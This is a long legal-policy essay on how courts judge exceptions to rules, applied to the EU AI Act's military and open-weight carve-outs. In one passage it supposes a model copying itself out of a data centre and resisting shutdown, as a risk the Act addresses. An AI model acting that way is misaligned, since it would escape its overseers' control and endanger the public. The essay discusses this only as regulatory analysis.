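The most likely explanation is that the Court infers the effect of an exception from its terms, as it did with the prosecutors in Hesse. If the exempt activity is a close substitute for the restricted one, and the exception is permanent and open to everyone, the Court assumes that the exception could make the rule ineffective. The Court has not put it this way in any judgment, but this reading fits most of the national cases, including those that governments won.

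### Four reasons to care about an exception

Suppose a town bans glass bottles on its beach but exempts a restaurant owned by the mayor's brother. The ban may still keep some glass off the sand, but its real purpose may be to send the beach kiosks' customers to the restaurant. An exception can reveal a hidden motive like this, and its size hardly matters. But it is weaker evidence of such a motive in a law that hundreds of legislators negotiated, because a concession to an industry shows that the industry has influence without showing that the rest of the law is a pretext.

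An exception can also make a rule ineffective, even if everyone acted honestly. This reason fits best in the suitability test. It is the only one of the four reasons that depends mainly on numbers, such as how many customers walk from the kiosk to the restaurant.

The brewer can also fairly object to unequal treatment, because the law burdens the kiosks and not the restaurant, even if the ban works well. Success on this ground may bring the brewer little. Rossi (2012) points out in *Inkonsequente Gesetzgebung* ("Inconsistent Legislation") that a legislature can cure unequal treatment by relieving the disadvantaged group, by burdening the favoured one, or by treating both in some new way; Austria chose the second option.

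The remaining reason is that an exception may contradict the law's own aim, as when the EU required equal insurance premiums for men and women but let Member States opt out indefinitely. In German constitutional law, the corresponding duty is called *Folgerichtigkeit*, which roughly means that a legislature must follow through on the principle it has chosen. Rossi compares it to Goethe's line about being free in the first step and a servant in the second.

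Rossi's best example comes from tax law. Germany stopped letting commuters deduct the cost of the first 20 kilometres of their journey to work but kept a deduction for every kilometre after that. The constitutional court found that the law mixed contradictory aims and had no overall concept. Rossi observes that this objection would not have applied if the legislature had abolished the deduction altogether.

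These reasons call for different evidence and allow different defences. A government can answer the charge of a hidden motive by showing that its motive was honest, but this does not make an ineffective rule work. It can sometimes answer a complaint about unequal treatment by citing administrative difficulty, as the EU did when it left chemical plants out of emissions trading, though such difficulty is a poor answer to the charge that a rule achieves nothing.

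### Is consistency a separate test?

In *Consistency and Coherence as Conditions for Justification of Member State Measures*, Mathisen (2010) distinguishes two ideas that the Court's wording does not separate. A measure is consistent if nothing counteracts its aim, and coherent if it makes sense as a means to that aim. Exempting the restaurant makes the beach ban inconsistent, because the restaurant's bottles bring back some of the glass that the ban removes. A ban on green bottles alone would be incoherent, because a bottle's colour does not affect whether its glass cuts people's feet.

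The wording does not reliably show which idea a court has in mind. Harbo compares language versions and finds that the German uses *Kohärenz* and the Danish uses a word closer in meaning to connection or unity than to the absence of contradiction.

Mathisen argues that neither idea is fundamentally new or separate from the usual proportionality review. On this view, an exception counts against a rule only if it casts doubt on the rule's aim or on one of the steps of that review. He expects courts will often have to accept some inconsistency. If "nothing" were allowed to counteract a rule's aim, nearly every law would fail, including many that do more good than harm.

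He also argues that governments can more easily justify a consistent measure, even a fairly restrictive one. A government that wants a strict rule therefore has a legal incentive to apply it consistently.

Langer and Sauter (2017) devote a full article, *The consistency requirement in EU law*, to the requirement. *“Consistency” and fundamental freedoms* (2013) examines the Court's judgments on direct taxation. It treats consistency as a central requirement of justice, finds that the Court applies it inconsistently, and proposes a different consistency test for each stage of proportionality review.

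That proposal has some appeal, because the reasons for caring about exceptions belong at different stages. Evidence of a hidden motive bears on whether the aim is legitimate, evidence of displacement on whether the measure is suitable, and a sense that the law singles out one business on the final balance. The Court considers all three under suitability, which makes it hard to tell from a judgment what was wrong with the law.

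### How much can move before the rule achieves nothing?

Suppose an activity causes 100 units of risk a year, 60 in an area that a new rule covers and 40 in an area it exempts. The rule halves the risk in the area it covers, which removes 30 units. If nothing else changes, the total falls from 100 to 70.

But some of the activity may move. Let *d* be the share of the removed risk that moves to the exempt area, and let *h* be how great that risk is there compared with what it was before. If *h* is 1, the activity is as dangerous as it used to be, and if *h* is 2, it is twice as dangerous. The exempt area then gains 30 × *d* × *h* units, so the net gain from the rule is

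30 − 30*dh* = 30(1 − *dh*).

| Share that moves (*d*) | Relative danger in the exempt area (*h*) | Risk added there | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 6 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 36 | −6 |

The formula does not include the 40 units of exempt risk. If the exempt area caused 400 units instead, the gain from the rule would still be 24, though that would be only about 5% of the total of 460. The rule becomes useless when *d* times *h* reaches 1, and harmful beyond that, however large the exempt risk is.

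If the activity is no more dangerous in the exempt area, the rule's gain falls to zero only when all of the risk it removed moves there. A challenger who cannot show that all of it moves has to show that the activity becomes more dangerous when it moves. The New Nicotine Alliance made this type of argument against the snus ban.

The gap still matters for the final balance, because the regulated businesses bear the same burden whether the public gains 30 units or 24. It is also a good reason to extend the rule, since halving the risk in both areas would remove 50 units, more than twice as much as the partial rule removes with *d* at 0.2 and *h* at 1. But that argument should be put to a legislature, because a court that struck the rule down would bring back the 24 units of risk it had removed.

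This arithmetic applies to only one of the four reasons, ineffectiveness. It cannot explain *Hartlauer*, where the law failed the test even though the share that moved seems to have been close to zero.

### When one disaster is enough

Adding up units makes sense for harms like cut feet, where each injury is separate. It works less well for a disaster that either area could cause alone, and much of the case for frontier AI rules rests on such harms.

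Suppose each area has a 10% chance of causing the disaster, and the two risks are independent. The chance that neither causes it is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the total risk is 19%. A rule that halves the risk in one area, from 10% to 5%, raises the chance of avoiding the disaster to 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%, and cuts the total risk to 14.5%.

If the exempt area instead has a 90% chance of causing the disaster, the total risk starts at 91%, and the same rule lowers it only to 90.5%. The regulated companies have done as much as before, but the risk to the public falls by half a percentage point instead of four and a half. Here the size of the exempt risk does matter, because making one area safer reduces the total risk very little if the other is likely to cause the disaster anyway.

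The rule still achieves something, though. If the disaster would kill a million people, lowering its probability by half a percentage point saves 5,000 lives on average. A court could hardly dismiss that under the suitability test. The companies would have a better argument at the final stage of review, especially if their costs were high and the legislature could have dealt with the larger risk first.

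Treating the two 10% risks as independent may overstate how much the rule helps. If the same people would cause the disaster by whichever route was open, the two risks are the same 10%, and halving one of them leaves the total at 10%. A challenger can't tell whether this is the case from the sizes of the two areas, and would need evidence about who creates the risk and how easily they can change route.

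### Who has to supply the numbers?

Courts seldom have figures for *d* or *h*, so the burden of proof often decides the case. A company challenging a national law has to identify an exempt activity and show that it is plausibly comparable. The government must then explain why the law treats the two differently, and if it cannot, the doubt counts against it, as in *Hartlauer*. If the company challenges an EU law, the legislature must still show its criteria, but any remaining doubt counts in its favour, as in the snus case.

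The government knows why it made the exception and can collect the data, which is a good reason to make it explain itself. But if it also had to prove how people will behave, it could not act early against a new danger, because any figure for displacement is a guess until the rule takes effect. Asking for a reason at the start and for data later, as the Court did with emissions trading, seems a fair compromise.

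Rossi doubts that a duty to give reasons would help. He reports an extreme view among German scholars that the legislature owes the public only a law. He does not go that far, but he is unsure who "the legislature" is for this purpose, or whether judges should test the law against its text or the official explanation. He also expects drafters to protect themselves by listing several purposes. He believes they cannot add reasons afterwards, but the Court of Justice let Hesse change its justification for retiring prosecutors at 65.

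### Brazil's ban on retreaded tyres

Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, a ban can qualify as necessary and still fail because of its exceptions. Brazil had banned imports of retreaded tyres, which are worn tyres with a new tread. They become waste sooner than new tyres, and heaps of waste tyres can catch fire or collect rainwater in which mosquitoes breed. But Brazil let in retreaded tyres from its partners in MERCOSUR, a South American trade bloc. Its courts had also issued injunctions that let local companies import used tyres to retread.

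The European Communities, as the EU was then known at the WTO, brought a complaint. They argued that the imported used tyres did the same environmental damage as imported retreads, according to *WTO Panel decision in Brazil*, a note from the American Society of International Law. This is the comparator argument from *Hartlauer*, which concerned dentistry.

The WTO's main treaty on goods lets governments restrict trade where this is necessary to protect health. The article that allows this opens with a further condition, called the *chapeau*, which forbids governments to apply such a measure in a way that amounts to arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries, or to a disguised restriction on trade.

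The panel that first heard the case accepted in June 2007 that the ban was necessary. *Brazil–Tyres* (2007), a commentary on the ruling, explains that the panel found used tyres were arriving in such numbers that they had "significantly undermined" the ban, while imports from MERCOSUR had not increased significantly. The panel therefore objected to the used tyres but not to the MERCOSUR exemption. According to a passage quoted by the Center for Inter-legality Research, the panel also did not object to the exemption because Brazil had adopted it after a binding MERCOSUR ruling, so the panel did not think Brazil had acted from "capricious or unpredictable reasons".

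The Appellate Body, which heard appeals from WTO panels, agreed that the ban was necessary but disagreed about the exceptions. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, it held that the test was whether the discrimination could be justified in light of the measure's objective. Both exceptions failed that test. Brazil had a real duty to its MERCOSUR partners, but that duty did not make a retreaded tyre from Uruguay less of a health risk than one from Europe.

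The panel had asked mainly whether the exceptions cancelled the gain, while the Appellate Body asked whether a good reason supported them. Under the Appellate Body's approach, even a small exception can defeat a rule. The reason must also relate to the rule's aim, a point on which the Court of Justice is more forgiving. The Court accepted an exception that let a pharmacist's heirs keep the business for a year to protect the family's property, and in *Digibet* it relied on the division of powers between the German Länder. Neither reason relates to safe medicines or gambling addiction. The Court's approach is more realistic, since governments have to pursue several aims at once, but it also makes exceptions easier to excuse.

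The WTO's method is clearer. The Appellate Body could object to the exceptions while accepting that the ban did something for public health, and Brazil could comply by removing the exceptions. When the Court of Justice objects to an unjustified exception, it has to declare the whole measure unsuitable, even if the measure was doing some good.

### Smoking rooms and corner pubs

German lawyers have argued longest about whether it is fair to require consistency of a parliament. The debate centres on a judgment of 30 July 2008 about smoking bans in Baden-Württemberg and Berlin. Both Länder had banned smoking in pubs and restaurants but allowed it in separate side rooms. Two publicans complained that their pubs had only one room, so they had nowhere to put a smoking room. They said that about 70% of their customers smoked and that the ban would ruin them.

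Six of the eight judges found for the publicans, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints in "ban on smoking" cases successful* (2008). The majority held that a total ban would have been constitutional because health weighs so heavily. But the two Länder had allowed smoking rooms out of regard for publicans and smokers, and so were pursuing health "with reduced vigour". They had to "carry through this decision consistently", so they could not give health full weight against the survival of small pubs when they had given it less weight against the interests of large ones.

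The court gave the Länder until the end of 2009 to choose between a strict ban and fairer exceptions. Until then, pubs could allow smoking if they were no larger than 75 square metres, had no side room, served no prepared meals and admitted only adults.

The German approach differs from the EU requirement. The judges accepted that the bans reduced passive smoking, and used consistency at the last step of proportionality to decide how much weight to give the health aim.

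Rossi thinks the court made a mistake in the weighing. Suppose health weighs 10 kilos. The legislature weighs it against the interests of publicans with side rooms, allows smoking there, and ends up with 7 kilos' worth of protection. The court then counted health as only 7 kilos when it weighed the interests of the corner pubs. Rossi argues that it should have started from 10, because the 7 kilos were the result of the earlier weighing. On his account, the court itself gave the same danger two different weights.

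The comparison was doubtful too. Cornils (2008), in *Folgerichtiger Nichtraucherschutz* ("Consistent Protection of Non-Smokers"), argues that a separate smoking room takes nothing away from non-smokers, who can stay in the main room. In a single-room pub, everybody breathes the smoke. He believes that consistency should be a matter of equal treatment, and that if the judges had treated the pubs' complaint that way, they could hardly have avoided noticing this difference. The bans would then probably have survived. (The laws also exempted beer tents. These would have made a better comparator, since non-smokers there had no separate room to retreat to.)

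Judge Bryde made a similar point in dissent. He argued that the Länder had wanted every pub to have at least one smoke-free main room and had allowed exceptions only where they thought this was safe. They might not have fully succeeded, but he considered that a matter for them as legislators. Judge Masing, the other dissenter, saw no more reason to exempt corner pubs permanently than to exempt small companies from environmental rules that hit them hard. He would have required only hardship provisions to soften the transition. Unlike the majority, he thought a total ban would be unconstitutional.

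Bryde also warned, as Rossi notes, that contradictions in a law often result from compromise, which is how democracies legislate. A court that insists on consistency punishes the side that gave way. *Inconsistent legislation* makes the same case in English and adds that "consistent legislation tends to be disproportionate". If a parliament can defend a total ban in court more easily than a partial one, its safest legal option may be the one that is harshest on everyone else.

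Later events support this only in part. Shortly after the judgment, the court upheld Bavaria's strict ban, as the majority's reasoning implied it would. But according to the legal blog Head of Legal, the coalition that took power in Munich later that year used the court's guidance about exceptions to relax the ban. So in Bavaria, the demand for consistency gave politicians an argument for less protection. Consistent exceptions were also hard to design. In January 2012 the Federal Constitutional Court (2012) had to rule on a Hamburg law that allowed smoking rooms in drinking establishments but not in places that served food.

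Rossi disagrees with supporters of the 2008 judgment but fairly sets out their reply to the complaint about compromise. They argue that a government that restricts a fundamental right should have to justify its scheme as a whole, because a restriction may look reasonable in isolation but not alongside the other rules. They add that contradictions weaken people's trust in the law, and that a legislature that expects this kind of review will have to explain its choices to the public.

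The demand for an explanation is the strongest part of this reply. "We needed the votes" explains how an exception came about, but not why a publican should bear the burden. The majority had also left room for compromise, since the Länder could still choose weaker protection as long as they did not place nearly all of the remaining burden on the businesses least able to bear it.

The reply is weaker when nobody designed the gap to hurt anyone and no principle explains exactly where the line falls. Emissions trading covered paper mills but not aluminium smelters, and a court that insisted on a principled line might have left the EU with no scheme at all. The Court of Justice avoids this result by letting the EU legislature proceed in steps. American courts tolerate partial economic rules even more readily.

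Rossi concedes that if courts must review consistency, they should do so under suitability. They would then be judging the means the legislature chose rather than the weight of its aims, and could still correct the result at the later steps. The Court of Justice already reviews consistency under suitability. It never has to decide how much weight health carries, so his main objection to the German judgment does not apply to it. But courts can correct the result later only if the law passes the suitability test. If it fails, they never reach the step where they would consider how much good it was doing.

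## The military and national security exclusion

EU lawmakers could close most of the gaps in the AI Act by amending it, but they may not have the power to close this one completely, because the EU Treaties leave national security to the Member States. This raises the question, which did not come up with dental clinics or aluminium smelters, of whether a legislature can be inconsistent for failing to regulate something outside its powers.

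### What Article 2(3) leaves out

Under Article 2(3), reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 2*, the Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law or affect the Member States' powers over national security. It also does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as they are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion applies regardless of who carries out the activity, so it covers private contractors as well as armies.

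In the Act, "exclusively" describes the purpose of a sale or use. The European Commission's summary of the rules, *Scope and objectives*, instead describes the exempt systems as "exclusively designed" for these purposes, which is a different test. Under the Act's wording, an ordinary translation program is exempt while an army uses it to read captured documents, even though nobody designed it for war.

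Lawmakers dealt with the mixed cases in the preamble, in the AI Act's *Recital 24*:

| What happens to the system | What the Act covers |
|---|---|
| A contractor sells it only to the army | Nothing |
| A contractor sells it to the army and the police | The contractor must comply, but the army's own use stays outside |
| A civilian agency takes over an army system, even temporarily | The agency must make sure that the system complies |
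| The army uses a system from the civilian market | The civilian sale, but not the army's use |

All these rules concern AI systems. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is only a component, which becomes part of a system when someone adds, for example, a chat interface. The extra duties for the most capable models fall on the model's provider. Article 2(3) mentions only systems, whereas Article 2(1) lists providers of general-purpose models separately, and the research exemptions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) cover both systems and models. This suggests that the military exclusion does not exempt model providers from their duties.

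A provider could reply that the omission was an accident, because the Council was already working on a military exclusion in 2021, before the Act had a chapter on general-purpose models. But a company that sells the same model to banks and armies does not supply it "exclusively" for military purposes, so it would owe the duties on either reading. The wording could matter only for a model that nobody outside defence or national security receives. Even then, a ministry that trained its own model could rely on the first part of Article 2(3), which protects national powers without mentioning systems.

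### How much is really outside the EU's power?

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union provides that "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Lawmakers rely on it for the whole exclusion in recital 24 of the AI Act. For military systems, they add that defence policy has its own character and that public international law is the more appropriate framework. This additional argument appeared earlier than the one based on Article 4(2). An early Council text, quoted in a European Center for Not-for-Profit Law paper on the Act's scope (ECNL (2022)), justified the exclusion by defence policy and international law, and the quoted passage does not mention Article 4(2).

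Suppose the restaurant on the beach stands on a naval base, where the town has no power to apply its bottle ban. The brewer can hardly accuse the town of favouring the restaurant or contradicting itself, since the town had no choice. But if all the bathers buy their bottles on the base, the ban still fails to protect their feet. A lack of power is therefore a defence against a complaint about motives or unequal treatment, but it does not make an ineffective rule work. In *Digibet*, the Court accepted a gap that followed from the division of powers, but that gap was also small and temporary.

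The EU also has more power over national security measures than governments sometimes claim. In *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18, 2020), the Court considered French and Belgian laws that required telecoms companies to keep records of their customers' communications. Several governments argued that EU privacy law did not apply because the records served national security. The Grand Chamber held that a national security purpose does not by itself take a measure outside EU law. The EU directive on privacy in electronic communications applies when a government orders companies to keep data, but not when an intelligence service collects the data itself without imposing duties on companies.

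The Court also defined national security as "protecting the essential functions of the State and the fundamental interests of society". This includes preventing terrorism and other activities that could seriously destabilise a country. Such threats differ in nature and seriousness from ordinary crime and the general risk of unrest, so a government cannot exempt police work from EU law just by calling it national security.

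The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that Article 2(3) may conflict with this ruling because it also exempts private companies. She treats the Court's case law as part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above the Act, so a future judgment might narrow the exclusion.

That may read too much into the ruling. The Court was interpreting one directive, which it contrasted with an older data protection directive. The older directive's security exclusion had covered data processing regardless of who carried it out, and Article 2(3) resembles that exclusion. *La Quadrature* does not clearly prevent the EU legislature from leaving more to the Member States than the Treaty requires.

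If the legislature excludes military and national security uses, it is making a choice that it has to defend. The EU already has a directive, from 2009, on how governments buy military equipment, although Member States can depart from it to protect essential security interests. It would therefore be hard to argue that the EU has no power over a company that sells software to an army. The legislature needs an objective reason to exclude such companies, as it did for leaving aluminium out of emissions trading. For an intelligence service's own work, Article 4(2) is probably reason enough. The boundary between the two categories is uncertain, and *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* calls the scope of EU law in this area "unclear and convoluted".

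The division also limits what a challenger could gain. The Court could perhaps strike out the exemption for private suppliers, which would extend the Act's duties to them, but it could not impose those duties on the state's own security work. A civilian developer would remain bound whether or not the exemption survived, unless it persuaded the Court to annul the duties that apply to civilian developers.

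### The same models in and out of uniform

Whether a military system is a fair comparator depends partly on the model it uses, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 indicates that armed forces largely use commercial models. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of contract records obtained through a lawsuit, reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". These prototypes became the basis of tools that the department now uses on its classified networks. Its unclassified portal, GenAI.mil, already offered Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise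 genAI portal*).

A contract dispute showed how interchangeable the models are. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", but the company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. A judge blocked one designation in August, but another was still before a different court.

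By then the department was already switching suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported a senior official's estimate in September that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other companies' models. This included all the work on Maven, a military data platform, which had moved months earlier. If a military can replace one commercial model with another that quickly, the models in its systems probably have a lot in common with their civilian versions.

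It may still differ in ways that affect the risk. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a document in which the department asked OpenAI for a version with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was a draft and that it had rejected the clause. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then told Biddle to disregard the confirmation. A model that rarely refuses would be easier to misuse, though not necessarily harder to control. Other differences reduce the risk. One US official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil did not let users build agents, so a task that took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours at work.

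European armed forces are doing much the same as American ones, whose practice cannot show whether an EU law is consistent. France's defence ministry awarded the French developer Mistral a three-year agreement in December 2025, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. Mistral said it would fine-tune models on defence data and run them on France's own infrastructure, Marchandon reported for Reuters. The uses include drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running a robotic unit called Pendragon, according to Thierry's *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (2026). Luxembourg's defence ministry also has a contract with Mistral, according to the company's *Government of Luxembourg integrates AI solutions across government operations* (2026).

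The French agreement also shows how hard it can be to apply the word "exclusively". It extends access to the CEA, France's atomic energy commission, which does both civilian and military research. A system the CEA used for both would not qualify for the military exclusion, although the Act's research exemption might cover some of the work.

There is less evidence of military systems entering civilian life. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) describes two projects funded by the European Defence Fund. One, worth €18 million, develops AI for settings with little data and involves the German company Hensoldt. The other, worth €13.5 million and led by the Spanish company Indra, automates the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. Both companies develop technology that also has civilian uses. But Hensoldt said that nobody had deployed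 its mission computers or military sensors for civilian purposes, so these examples show only that military systems could enter civilian use.

The critics Besliu interviewed make a better point about timing. The Act applies once a military system moves to civilian use, but Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argued that this is too late. By then, regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected the data or what they assumed when they trained the system. Recital 24 also makes the new user responsible for compliance, and that user may know even less than regulators about how the system was developed. No EU institution has the authority to track systems financed by the Defence Fund after a project ends.

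### Product safety, rights and loss of control

The answers to the four questions depend on which of the Act's aims one considers. If the aim is safe products, the exclusion hardly matters. An error in an army's drone navigation does not make a hospital's diagnostic software more dangerous to patients. The hospital also cannot avoid the rules by buying a military product, because the Act would apply as soon as doctors used it.

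Armies also have good reasons to want systems that work, and they have their own standards. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that defence procurement and certification standards are "de facto mandatory". Even if these standards are not strict enough, the Act makes civilian products as safe as it would without the exclusion.

The comparison is closer if the aim is to protect fundamental rights. The police and an intelligence service might run the same facial recognition software on the same crowd, and intrude on the people in it to much the same degree. Displacement is also easier than with products, since a government can move a surveillance programme from one agency to the other. Vogiatzoglou reports fears that governments will stretch "national security" to cover border management, and cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a bad precedent. The Court's definition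 in *La Quadrature* makes such relabelling harder, but the line between a threat to national security and one to public security is partly a matter of degree.

The main answer to this concern is that other law still protects people. EU data protection law continues to apply when, for instance, a security service uses personal data that an internet company first collected. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security. But EU data protection law does not cover some systems, such as those that process data only about people outside the EU. The Council of Europe's newer convention on AI adds little protection because it also has a national security exception. The exclusion leaves a gap in the protection of rights, but courts can still review much of what falls into it.

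The exclusion matters most for preventing a catastrophic loss of control. In the preamble, lawmakers mention problems of human control and models that copy themselves among the systemic risks of general-purpose models. If a model copied itself out of a data centre and resisted shutdown, it would make little difference to the public whether a bank or an army had been using it. An uncontrolled army model could harm the people whom the civilian rules protect, whereas a defective army translation tool mainly affects the army and the people it deals with.

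A civilian developer could therefore argue that a military model of the same capability is an almost perfect comparator, but it would still struggle to show that the exclusion defeats the Act's purpose. As long as armed forces rely on models that companies also sell to the public and place on the EU market, the Act's duties for those models reduce the risk in both settings. The Act does not cover the military system built around the model, or any model that a ministry trains for itself or a contractor trains only for defence. Military use can also add risks that the provider never tested for, since the army may give the model new tools or tune it on secret data.

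Developers have little reason to move into the exempt area to avoid these duties, because they would have to give up their civilian customers. Vogiatzoglou similarly doubts that building systems solely for national security to escape the Act would be profitable. On present evidence, then, Article 2(3) makes the Act an incomplete protection against loss of control, but not an unsuitable one. This could change if defence ministries began training their own frontier models, because the danger outside the Act might then be as large as the danger inside it. The civilian duties would still remove some risk, but the EU would have a weaker case that their benefits outweigh their burdens.

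### Does other law fill the military gap?

For weapons, the lawmakers' appeal to public international law is a serious argument. International humanitarian law requires armed forces to distinguish between soldiers and civilians, and treaties require most EU countries to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before adopting it. The AI Act has no comparable rules on whom an army may attack.

Governments disagree about whether existing humanitarian law is enough to govern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. On 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, meeting in Geneva, decided to start developing rules on these weapons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a group of experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide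 only afterwards whether it should be binding. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Most participating governments thought that the laws of war were not made for automated targeting decisions, but the 128 parties decide by consensus, so the majority could not start treaty negotiations.

The EU could present the Geneva decision as evidence that another forum is dealing with the problem. This argument resembles the step-by-step approach, except that the EU does not control the next step and any large military power can block it. In *Arcelor*, the Court gave no weight to separate national measures, and it might be just as sceptical of an international text that does not exist yet.

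A bigger problem is that the talks are about autonomous weapons. Even a strict treaty would probably not cover a model that plans naval supplies, writes military software or drafts contracts, though such a model could still be capable enough to escape control. The EU therefore cannot rely much on international law for loss of control, and would do better to cite Article 4(2) and the duties that already apply to commercial models.

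Contracts are a weaker substitute. Anthropic tried to set limits through its terms of supply, and the US government found other suppliers.

### A training pause that exempts the defence ministry

Suppose a Member State bans training any model with more than 10^26 operations on its territory for three years, because it fears that developers could lose control of such models, but exempts the defence ministry. A company from another Member State that wants to train such a model there sues. The national court finds that the AI Act leaves room for the ban, though whether it does is far from certain.

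The government might first argue that the pause protects national security and so lies outside EU law. This argument would probably fail under *La Quadrature*, because the pause restricts what private companies may do. The government also could not argue, as the EU can, that it had no power over the ministry, because Article 4(2) makes national security the government's own responsibility. The exemption is therefore entirely the government's choice.

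The company would then compare its training run with one by the ministry, and the government would need evidence that the two differ. The government might show that the ministry's computers have no connection to the internet. The company could reply that secrecy keeps out independent evaluators, who might notice a problem the ministry missed. The government also couldn't assume that a ministry will never have the computers for such work. According to Army Recognition, France's defence ministry has a classified AI supercomputer, Asgard, which it presents as the most powerful of its kind in Europe, although this doesn't show that Asgard could train a frontier model.

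How well the pause works depends heavily on who may use the exemption. Suppose four companies and the ministry each plan one training run, and each run has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster. Without the pause, the total risk is about 4.9%. A pause that exempts only the ministry reduces it to 1%. But if the exemption also covers the ministry's contractors, all four companies could sign defence contracts and train the same models, which would bring the risk back to 4.9%.

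This route is realistic, because ministries and AI developers already work closely together. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) describes joint research with the French ministry on robotics, automation and models that handle several kinds of data. During a pause, a company in such a partnership might continue its research and sell the results to civilian customers later. Its competitors would have a good case under *Hartlauer*, and would probably not have to wait until someone had used the loophole.

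The government would have a much better defence if the exemption covered only the ministry's own staff and computers, barred the transfer of models to companies, required safety tests and ended with the pause. It would still need a reason for the exemption, and the obvious one is that the country could otherwise fall behind its adversaries. That explains why the ministry wants the model, but training it would be just as dangerous. The Court has accepted reasons unrelated to safety, as it did for the pharmacist's heirs, but that exemption did not risk a national disaster.

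The government should therefore say that it wants as few training runs of this size as possible, and that it would accept the risk of one for defence but not of four more for profit. The pause and the exemption would then be consistent. If it said instead that no such run was acceptable, its own plans would contradict it. A court could accept the policy if the exemption covered only the ministry, but probably not if any company with a defence contract could use it.

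## Lighter duties for open-weight models

A developer would have to give up its civilian customers to escape the AI Act by working only for armies. Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download exempts the developer from little more than paperwork, though it may look easier, and developers of the most capable models must still do that paperwork.

### What the Act relaxes

The Act treats open-source systems and open-source models separately. Article 2(12) covers systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* quotes the provision, under which the Act "does not apply to AI systems released under free and open source licenses". The exemption does not cover systems that are high-risk, banned under Article 5, or subject to the transparency duties for chatbots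 and synthetic images in Article 50.

Nearly all the Act's duties for systems fall into these categories, so the exemption removes very few of them. *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide for open-source projects by the law firm Orrick, calls the exemption surprisingly limited.

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt open-source providers of general-purpose models from some duties. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text in force since July 2026, says they do not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on their models. Under *Article 54*, providers from outside the EU do not need a representative inside it. Neither exemption applies to a model with systemic risk.

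| Provider's duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Open-source model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
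| Evaluating the model, reducing risks, reporting incidents, security | No | No | Yes |

The lawmakers' explanation fits this pattern well. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 102* treats a general-purpose model as highly transparent if its developer has published the weights along with information on its architecture and use. Documentation is less useful when everyone can inspect the model itself. But weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so the duties on those two subjects remain, as the European Commission's *Recital 104* explains.

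Open weights don't fully replace the technical documentation, which also covers how the developer trained and tested the model and what the tests found. None of that can be learned from the weights. Every provider must still cooperate with the Commission, which can demand information and run its own evaluations, but the provider of an open model may not have the documentation ready.

Open-source general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk are still subject to the Act's rules for models. Articles 53(2) and 54(6), which lighten the duties for open-source models, expressly exclude models with systemic risk from that relief. The European Commission confirms in its *General FAQ* that providers of such models must notify the Commission and make the models safe and secure, whether or not they are open-source. Critics sometimes describe a much wider gap. Constantino and van der Linden conclude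 from Article 2(12) that these models escape the rules if they are open-source, but that article concerns systems, and lawmakers would have had no reason to write Articles 53(2) and 54(6) if open models were already outside the Act.

Constantino and van der Linden also see an inconsistency in individual rights, because they believe people harmed by an open-source system have no right to an explanation under Article 86. That right applies only to decisions based on certain high-risk systems, which the open-source exemption in Article 2(12) does not cover. If an insurer's software wrongly flags a customer as a likely fraudster, the customer's right to an explanation does not depend on whether the software is open or closed.

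### Free to use, change and share

The European Commission (2025) explained in its July 2025 guidelines which models qualify for the relief. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. A model does not qualify if its licence limits it to research, forbids redistribution, or requires companies with more than a certain number of monthly users to sign a separate agreement.

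The developer may not charge for the model either, and the Commission interprets payment broadly. A developer loses the relief if academics get the model free but businesses pay, or if the model is available only on the developer's own website and people have to pay or watch advertisements to use it. Collecting users' personal data also counts as payment, unless the developer needs the data solely for the model's security.

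Developers may still sell optional support or a premium version with extra features, as long as the basic model stays free. This is somewhat more generous than the preamble. The European Commission's *Recital 103* counts technical support as a way of monetising a component, without limiting this to support that customers must buy.

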